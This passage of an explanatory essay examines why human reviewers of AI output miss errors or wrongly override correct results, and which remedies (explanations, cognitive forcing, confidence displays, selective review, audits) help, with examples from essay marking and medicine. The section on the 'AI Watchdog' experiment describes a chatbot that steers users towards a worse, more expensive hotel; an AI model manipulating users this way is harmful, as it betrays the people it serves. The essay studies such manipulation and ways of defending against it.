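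log odds of final answer = 0.26 × log odds from the AI + 0.88 × log odds of own answer

This version assumes a 50% chance of disease beforehand. If she puts the chance of disease at 30% and the AI has good new evidence for 90%, her estimate should rise to 79%, but these weights bring it only to 46%. In the shared-shadow example, they bring it to 72%, so the two mistakes nearly cancel out.

The AI was an academic system from 2019, so a newer one might have different effects. But reviewers could easily make the same mistake about independence in other reviews. If a confident tone and the right keywords lead both a marking machine and a teacher to overrate a paragraph, the teacher may take the machine's high mark as independent confirmation of her own opinion.

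### How much reviewers differ in ability

Some reviewers are poor at the task itself. *The influence of face recognition ability and race* (Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026) compared people's judgements of facial similarity with the results of six facial recognition systems. Nearly 4,000 people took a standard face recognition test, and their ability varied widely. The highest scorers agreed most with the systems, according to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026). Dobolyi told the magazine that an average person may be no better than a particular system, and that organisations need to measure how good their reviewers are.

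University of Notre Dame's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* reports that accuracy also depended on the race of the viewer and of the face. This matters when police check a system's suggested match. The EU requires two trained people to verify a match, but this offers little protection if both are bad at telling strangers apart.

The study didn't measure whether good face recognisers catch a system's mistakes. They may be better at this, but their agreement with the systems could also mean that they have trouble with the same pairs of faces as the systems do. In the X-ray experiment, neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted which radiologists gained from its help. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy well gained more. Reviewers need to know when they are likely to be wrong, as well as how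 to do the task.

### Do people lose the skill to check?

Bainbridge's best-known irony is that automation leaves a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails, but takes away the practice they would need to do so. Skills deteriorate when people don't use them, and handling a failure is likely to require more skill than normal operation.

The best recent evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland, in which doctors looked for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. After their clinics introduced an AI that points out possible growths, the doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it, down from 28.4% before. Ong and colleagues regard this fall as clinically significant and a possible sign of dependence on the AI.

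The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors to use AI at random, so busier clinics or different patients could have affected the result. It measured how well doctors found adenomas by themselves, not whether they noticed ones the AI had missed. But a doctor who finds fewer adenomas unaided is less likely to notice one the AI has missed. The result therefore gives some support to the claim that relying on AI makes people worse overseers, though the cause would be lost practice at the task rather than the act of overseeing.

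Ong and colleagues worry even more about trainees, who may never acquire the skill, a problem they call "never skilling". A teacher who has marked essays for 20 years can probably review a machine's marks for some time before her judgement suffers. A new teacher who has only seen essays with a mark already attached may have no standard of their own to check it against.

### Time, authority and blame

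A reviewer may also notice or suspect an error and let it pass because of how the organisation treats her. Cigna's doctors had 1.2 seconds per denial, and some managers in Polish employment offices discouraged or forbade overrides. Careful checking also uses up the effort that AI is meant to save, a conflict that Jisc found in universities and that AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, describes in hospitals.

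Blame can discourage overrides even when a reviewer has enough time and full authority. Suppose a teacher who overrides a correct mark faces an angry head of department, which she rates as 10 units of trouble. If she approves a wrong mark, people blame the software, and she rates her trouble as only 1 unit. By Horvitz's threshold formula, she can expect less trouble from overriding only if she is more than 10 ÷ (1 + 10), or about 91%, sure that the machine is wrong. If both mistakes caused her equal trouble, the threshold would be 50%. The bail judges who could point to an algorithm's advice if a release went badly faced a similar imbalance.

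*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that motivating reviewers by paying them for accurate results becomes ever more expensive as the machine improves. Suppose careful reading raises the teacher's catch rate from 0 to 60%, introduces no new errors and takes effort she values at 60 cents a script. If the machine's error rate is 10%, careful reading makes the final mark six percentage points more likely to be right, so she needs a bonus of at least $10 per right mark to justify the effort. If the error rate is 1%, she needs at least $100, and she would collect it 99% of the time even without reading carefully. The proof builds on work by Bastani and Cachon, which *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises as showing that stronger AI can make vigilance harder to reward.

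Experiments give further reason to doubt that pressure is enough to make reviewers catch errors. Telling pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference in Mosier and colleagues' simulator, and a chance to earn $120 for accuracy did not significantly change how AI affected the radiologists. Pilots who felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but that feeling can't be assigned at random, so they may have been more careful people to begin with.

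### When do people trust a machine too little?

The same radiologists who were misled by an AI's uncertain predictions also gave its evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment ignored most of their AI's good advice. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's co-authors, described the situation in radiology as "stuck between distrust and dependence" in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

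Whether a person leans towards trust or distrust seems to depend partly on whether she has already formed an opinion, as the earlier experiments with dermatologists and inexperienced radiologists suggested. But an AI can still mislead someone who has formed one. In the X-ray experiment, the AI's estimates improved the judgements of radiologists who had been unsure and worsened the judgements of those who had been confident that a disease was absent.

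A reviewer's trust also depends on which errors she has seen. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasting mistakes became less willing to use it, even when it had beaten a human forecaster. Reviewers therefore tend to distrust a system after seeing its mistakes, and to become complacent after a long run of results that look right. A teacher who sees the machine give a brilliant essay zero may start rejecting its correct marks, while still accepting undeserved credit for keywords because she has never noticed it.

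Workload and blame can also affect whether a reviewer accepts the machine's answer. A busy reviewer who needs permission to override it will usually accept it whatever she thinks, while a specialist with a strong opinion will often ignore it if she faces no consequences for doing so. Urging all reviewers to be more sceptical would therefore make some of them worse at reviewing. It also would not have corrected the radiologists' mistake about independence, since they already gave the AI too little weight.

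## What makes human review work better?

Most proposals for improving review change what the reviewer sees, which cases she gets or how her employer treats her. Any of these changes can affect both her catch rate and her wrongful override rate. If the machine gets 950 of 1,000 marks right, each percentage point added to the teacher's catch rate corrects half a script on average, while each point added to her wrongful override rate spoils 9.5. So a change that makes her more suspicious of every mark has to raise her catch rate by 19 points to make up for each extra point of wrongful overrides. A study that reports only a fall in overreliance hasn't shown that its remedy works, because wrongful overrides may have risen too.

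### Explanations

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) tested an obvious remedy, having the AI explain its answers, on more than 1,500 online participants. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Everyone who had its help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as the words that most influenced the answer.

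On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, the AI alone 84% and the two together 89%, a clear case of complementarity. When people also saw an explanation, they were right 88% of the time. No kind of explanation, even one written by a person, did significantly better than the confidence figure alone on any of the tasks. On the beer reviews and the admission test, explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, so they were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

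The book reviews were an exception. Explanations made people about 5% more accurate on the reviews the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see those errors for themselves and learned to be wary because they found out after each review whether they had been right. The result gives little reason to expect explanations to help a teacher who is looking for subtle errors without feedback.

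The team also tried adding a counter-argument whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. They still had to solve the hard cases themselves and got no help with the AI's confident errors.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that people ignore an explanation if using it is as much work as doing the task. Participants had to find the one real exit among four in a maze, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The AI explained its choice by highlighting a route to the exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, this route went through a wall.

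On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route had no measurable effect on overreliance. On the largest mazes, which took a lot of effort to solve from scratch, it reduced overreliance and raised overall accuracy, so people weren't just rejecting more answers regardless of whether they were right. Written directions such as "left, left, up" worked no better than no explanation, because they also took a lot of effort to follow. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue where it crossed a wall, and the 15 participants accepted none of the wrong answers.

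By this reasoning, a marking tool that writes a paragraph about why an essay deserves 14 just gives the teacher more to read. A tool that highlights the sentence behind each point lets her see in seconds that one of the sentences only mentions a keyword. Highlighting would help less with marks that are too low, because the tool won't highlight a sentence that deserved a point but didn't get one.

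The mazes were also unusually favourable because every wrong answer came with an explanation that exposed the mistake, but a language model can write a convincing reason for a wrong mark. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which explanations led people to overestimate the accuracy of a language model's answers.

### Making reviewers think before they agree

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives the examples of checklists and of "time-outs" before a doctor settles on a diagnosis.

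The best-known test with AI is by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace one ingredient to cut carbohydrates while keeping the flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose for themselves first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it. The results for picking out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates were:

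| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the catch rate, although people who had no AI did much better still on the same questions. Yet overall accuracy barely changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so these figures imply that people's accuracy on the other three quarters fell:

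without forcing: (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) ÷ 0.75 = 0.72

with forcing: (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) ÷ 0.75 = 0.67

That five-point drop could be partly chance. But if a teacher's two rates changed by the same amounts, then in 1,000 scripts she would correct nine or ten more errors and wrongly change about 48 more correct marks. Cognitive forcing is therefore a much better idea when the machine is often wrong than when it is nearly always right.

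People also have to be willing to keep using the design. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and Buçinca told Communications of the ACM that people disliked them, though in the published ratings people were only slightly less keen to use them often, and the difference was not significant. Another researcher told the magazine that professionals in healthcare or law may put up with the extra effort, while people doing routine tasks typically abandon systems that require it. But asking teachers which review screen they like best is a poor way for a school to choose one, because in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the people who most trusted and liked the system tended to do worst when the AI was wrong.

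Later results have been mixed. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports that people relied less on wrong suggestions when they saw only part of an explanation and had to work out the rest. It found this in two studies, one with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and one with 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. But judging first did not help the doctors who classified heart sounds. *AI Watchdog* (2026) also cites work by Vejandla and colleagues in which cognitive forcing did not reduce bias in AI-assisted decisions about mental health emergencies.

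In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, 150 people talked to a chatbot that tried to steer them, for instance towards a worse and more expensive hotel. Without protection, people followed its steering 71.7% of the time. A warning at the right moment cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the others. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment can't show that requiring a reply makes the warning less effective. It does suggest that a school should try a simple warning before it makes teachers fill in a box for every mark.

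### Confidence displays, warnings and training

A confidence figure can show a reviewer where to concentrate if it is calibrated, meaning that judgements given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested calibrated figures in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants decided whether statements were true or false, and sometimes saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true.

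People were significantly more accurate with the estimate than without it. A simplified version that gave only one of three levels worked about as well as the exact figure. But when the AI was confident, people using it were less accurate than the AI alone, because they didn't follow it often enough. They gave about the right weight to the AI's estimate but too much to their own opinion. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the X-ray experiment described earlier, where they attributed the problem to people giving too little weight to the AI's evidence, so the cause seems to vary with the task or the people.

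Some people accept any machine judgement above a fixed confidence level. One participant in a study by Bansal and colleagues used 85%. This saves time and prevents most overrides of correct judgements, but it lets through every error above the threshold.

The wording of a warning may matter too. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, by Vicente and Matute, describes three experiments in a medical setting. In one, participants learned the AI's error rate either as its accuracy (such as "right 90% of the time") or as its risk of error (such as "wrong 10% of the time"). Emphasising the risk better protected participants from picking up the AI's bias. This result is more encouraging than that of the hiring and lending experiment, where an explicit warning made no difference. A school that adopted the risk wording would still need to check that its teachers didn't also start rejecting more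 correct marks.

Training is popular, but there is limited evidence that it improves human review. *AI Watchdog* also tested a briefing about the chatbot's tricks before the conversation began. Briefed participants followed the steering about 60% of the time, but the difference from the unprotected group was not quite statistically significant. The briefing didn't significantly improve their ability to point out the tricks either. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019), an older trial without AI, gave some doctors an exercise meant to counter bias in diagnosis. The doctors believed it worked, but their diagnoses were no more accurate. Favourable feedback after training is therefore poor evidence that reviewers have improved.

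These interventions were short and general. Practice on a particular machine's real mistakes, followed by the right answers, might work better. The studies with feedback described earlier give some reason for hope.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

For selective review, a school sets a threshold for the machine's confidence, releases the marks above it and sends the rest to a teacher. Suppose the 200 scripts on which the machine is least certain contain 30 of its 50 errors. The teacher has a catch rate of 0.60 and a wrongful override rate of 0.05. The table shows what happens if she reviews different groups of scripts:

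| Scripts she reviews | Errors among them | Errors corrected | Right marks spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 200 least certain | 30 | 18 | 8.5 | +9.5 |
| The other 800 | 20 | 12 | 39 | −27 |
| All 1,000 | 50 | 30 | 47.5 | −17.5 |

If she reviews only the 200, accuracy rises from 95% to 95.95%. If she reviews everything, with exactly the same skill, it falls to 93.25%. Reviewing a group of scripts improves accuracy only if the machine's error rate in that group is high enough:

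error rate > w ÷ (c + w) = 0.05 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 7.7%

The machine gets 15% of the 200 doubtful scripts wrong and only 2.5% of the rest. Reviewing just those 200 at two minutes each takes less than seven hours, compared with 33 for all the scripts, so the reviewer has time to read each one more carefully. Because the machine is wrong about roughly one in seven of them, she is also less likely to stop expecting errors.

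The calculation assumes that doubtful scripts are no harder for her than others. They may well be harder, and in the earlier experiment people often couldn't answer the 122 low-confidence questions either. If she caught only 28% of the errors in the 200 scripts, the whole gain would disappear.

A school also needs a good measure of the machine's uncertainty. In *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2025) got one by having small language models mark every answer 20 times. For example, if 14 of the 20 attempts gave an answer 0.75 points, its mark was 0.75 and its certainty was 70%. The answers came from 46 graduate students and covered 130 programming questions. Human markers had also marked them.

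The models gave inconsistent marks more often on answers they had marked wrongly. Sending the low-certainty answers to people produced more accurate marks than full automation and took 40% to 90% less time than marking everything by hand. When Korthals and colleagues combined three models, 70% to 90% of the students' grades fell within the range of the human markers' grades.

However, the researchers only simulated human review, by replacing each flagged mark with one that a randomly chosen human marker had given the same answer. The results therefore apply to reviewers who mark the flagged answers from scratch. A teacher who can see the model's mark might do worse, which is a good reason to hide it.

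The researchers chose their threshold with a common measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × useful flags ÷ (2 × useful flags + unnecessary flags + missed errors)

In the marking example, this is 60 ÷ (60 + 170 + 20) = 0.24. F1 gives equal weight to an unnecessary flag and a missed error. A school that would rather waste two minutes of a teacher's time than give a student the wrong grade should probably flag more scripts than would maximise F1, as long as the extra scripts contain enough errors to be worth reviewing.

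### When should the machine decide alone?

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky offer a way to choose the threshold from data on how people behave. They measured how often people were right after seeing each level of AI confidence. If the AI puts the probability that a statement is true at 95%, simply following it is right 95% of the time. If people who see that figure are right only 88% of the time, the AI should decide. At 55%, people might be right 70% of the time, in which case they should decide. (The 88% and 70% are illustrations.)

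They used these measurements to predict how well five arrangements would work, then tested all five. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and sent the others to people along with its estimate. Hiding the estimate worked about equally well, because people learned little from its uncertain estimates. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases well rather than from having a person and the AI work on the same case.

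The 2024 experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. The researchers then estimated the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model. The best arrangement would still send some cases to people, though far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the model decide everything. The researchers could estimate this without a new experiment because they already knew how people respond to each level of confidence.

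This seriously challenges human review as a way of correcting errors, at least for this type of task. The participants were ordinary people checking statements from a database, with no special knowledge of each case. A caseworker who can phone a family has more to contribute, and a person facing a serious decision may want a human reviewer for reasons other than accuracy.

Professional responsibility can also get in the way of selective review. In a pilot described in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), clinicians had to verify AI-drafted reports completely because they were professionally responsible for them, even though the AI was highly accurate. A hospital that wants its doctors to check only a fifth of the reports has to decide who is responsible for the rest, because doctors who remain responsible for every report have good reason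 to read them all.

### Errors the machine makes with confidence

In the marking example, 20 of the 50 errors are among the 800 scripts the teacher never sees, so selective review would catch only 60% of the errors even if she were perfect. Having the machine mark the scripts again won't necessarily reveal the rest, because a machine that is consistently too strict can give the same low mark every time and appear completely certain. Korthals and colleagues found that their models tended to mark too harshly, and that taking the most common of 20 marks reduced this bias without removing it.

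Random audits are the simplest protection. If the teacher takes a random 100 of the 800 scripts the machine marked with high confidence and marks them from scratch, she should expect to find two or three errors. Correcting them barely improves the results of this exam. But after ten similar exams, the school would have audited 1,000 scripts and found about 25 errors. If 15 of those involved drawings, it could send every drawing to a teacher from then on, whatever the machine's confidence.

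Some errors, like the AI's bias in the hiring and lending experiment, become visible only across many cases. Gaube and colleagues suggest that in a hospital, radiologists correct individual reports, a senior radiologist audits decisions and a safety officer watches for changes in the AI's performance over time. A school could similarly compare the AI's average marks for different groups of students with the marks teachers gave them on other work. If there was a gap, the school would know which scripts to read, though the gap wouldn't prove that the AI was biased.

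Appeals can also catch errors that the automated marker made with high confidence, because a student knows what she wrote. They can't replace audits, because students rarely complain about generous marks, but a school can use them to find errors in other students' marks. If five students successfully appeal their marks on question 3, the school should check everyone's marks on that question. Robodebt carried on for years partly because the department didn't use successful appeals to look for errors in other cases.

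Seeded errors could become a routine part of the job, as they are for airport security officers. They might also make reviewers more alert by making errors less rare, but the simple model of doubt scores in the previous section suggests that reviewers would likely spoil more correct marks too. With ten errors in 1,000 scripts, the teacher's best policy was to catch one of them. If the school adds 100 seeded errors and she adjusts to the new error rate, she will catch about five of the ten real errors but also spoil about 18 correct marks. The school should accept that only if it considers a missed error roughly five times as bad as a spoiled mark. Otherwise it should seed fewer errors and use them to measure how well review works, rather than to make reviewers more alert.

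### Giving reviewers a job they can do

These remedies work only if the reviewer is able and willing to use them. Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight: power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and fitting intentions. These can help an organisation work out why its review is failing. If teachers notice wrong marks but need a manager's permission to change them, a better screen won't help. If they catch most planted errors in the morning but few in the afternoon, the school should shorten their shifts before it pays for more training. If they miss the same errors however rested they are, they may lack the marking scheme or knowledge of the subject.

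Motivation is the hardest condition to arrange. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* studied it directly in workshops with four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed the experience and designed a better interface on paper.

Many reviewers of AI-graded tests began by checking every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes, such as points it had awarded without justification, or to make sure borderline students got a fair mark. Some concentrated on tests that were easy and enjoyable to mark, which is understandable but could leave the hardest answers unchecked.

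The participants wanted to know exactly what their job was and how the AI reached its marks. They also wanted to contribute something meaningful and talk to other reviewers. The researchers turned these wishes into twelve design considerations, drawing on research on job satisfaction.

The workshops didn't test whether the new designs help people catch more errors, and making the job more pleasant may not make reviewers more effective. But the participants' preferences fit well with selective review, because reviewers use their expertise when they settle 200 difficult cases and have little reason to feel that they make a difference when they approve 1,000 mostly correct ones. Talking to colleagues also has a practical use, because a teacher who mentions an odd mark may find that everyone else has seen the same one.

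### Should some medical AI work without a clinician's check?

In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025), the legal scholar Nicholson Price argues that health systems rely too much on the doctor in the room to make AI safe. Doctors often have too little time and training to catch the AI's errors, and many places have no suitable doctor. He told Michigan Law that if a tool does an ophthalmologist's job but needs an ophthalmologist to check its answers, "you just lost the value of the tool".

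Suppose 100 people in a remote region have an eye disease, and the only specialist has time to check images for a fifth of the population. If she has to confirm every result, and she and the AI together detect 95% of the cases they check, they will find 19 of the 100. An AI that works alone and detects 85% will find 85 if everyone gets a scan. It will also wrongly reassure 15 people, but if the specialist had to confirm every result, 80 wouldn't get a scan.

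The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises Price's alternative proposals. As long as doctors remain involved, hospitals should give them clear and limited roles, with training and support. In the longer term, developers should design some systems to work where there is little medical expertise, and regulators should test how those systems perform with minimal supervision. After approval, experts would audit random samples of the results.

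Other critics agree that the present arrangement is unfair to doctors. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a specialist who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan where an AI has flagged probable cancer. If she follows the AI, the patient may have unnecessary and harmful treatment. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she may be liable if the AI turns out to be right. *Who's really in the loop?* (The Lancet, 2026) calls this kind of oversight more symbolic reassurance than real protection.

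One reply is to keep the doctor's review and make it effective. In a commentary that Duke Health's *Comment* summarises, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen argue that a doctor's judgement protects patients only if she knows the system, has time to assess its output, has the authority to challenge it and can intervene in practice. Hospitals should plan for this from when they buy a system until they retire it. For the thyroid specialist, that might mean making it as easy to record a reason for overriding the AI as for following it, and protecting her if she made a reasonable judgement that proved wrong.

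This reply is convincing for a hospital that already has the specialist, but it doesn't help the remote region, which lacks one. As a compromise, the AI could clear patients there alone, and a specialist could see only those it flags, since they will need her for treatment anyway. She could correct the AI's false alarms but not the cases it missed, so the region would still need to audit the patients the AI had cleared.

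Price's proposal depends on testing, which one of his examples shows is difficult. An algorithm learned to detect pneumonia from X-rays and did well at the hospital that developed it, but failed at others because it relied on features of the first hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. A doctor looking at one X-ray at a time might never have noticed this, which supports Price's case for testing. But the example also shows that a system can pass its tests in one place and fail in another, and clinics without specialists are the least able to run their own tests. Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, acknowledges that medical AI's errors often go unnoticed and that many kinds fall outside regular reporting. He wants regulators, charities and university hospitals to develop shared standards so that poorer clinics don't have to do this work alone.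 Until somebody pays for the audits, removing the doctor's check would leave patients at those clinics with even less protection against a system's confident mistakes.
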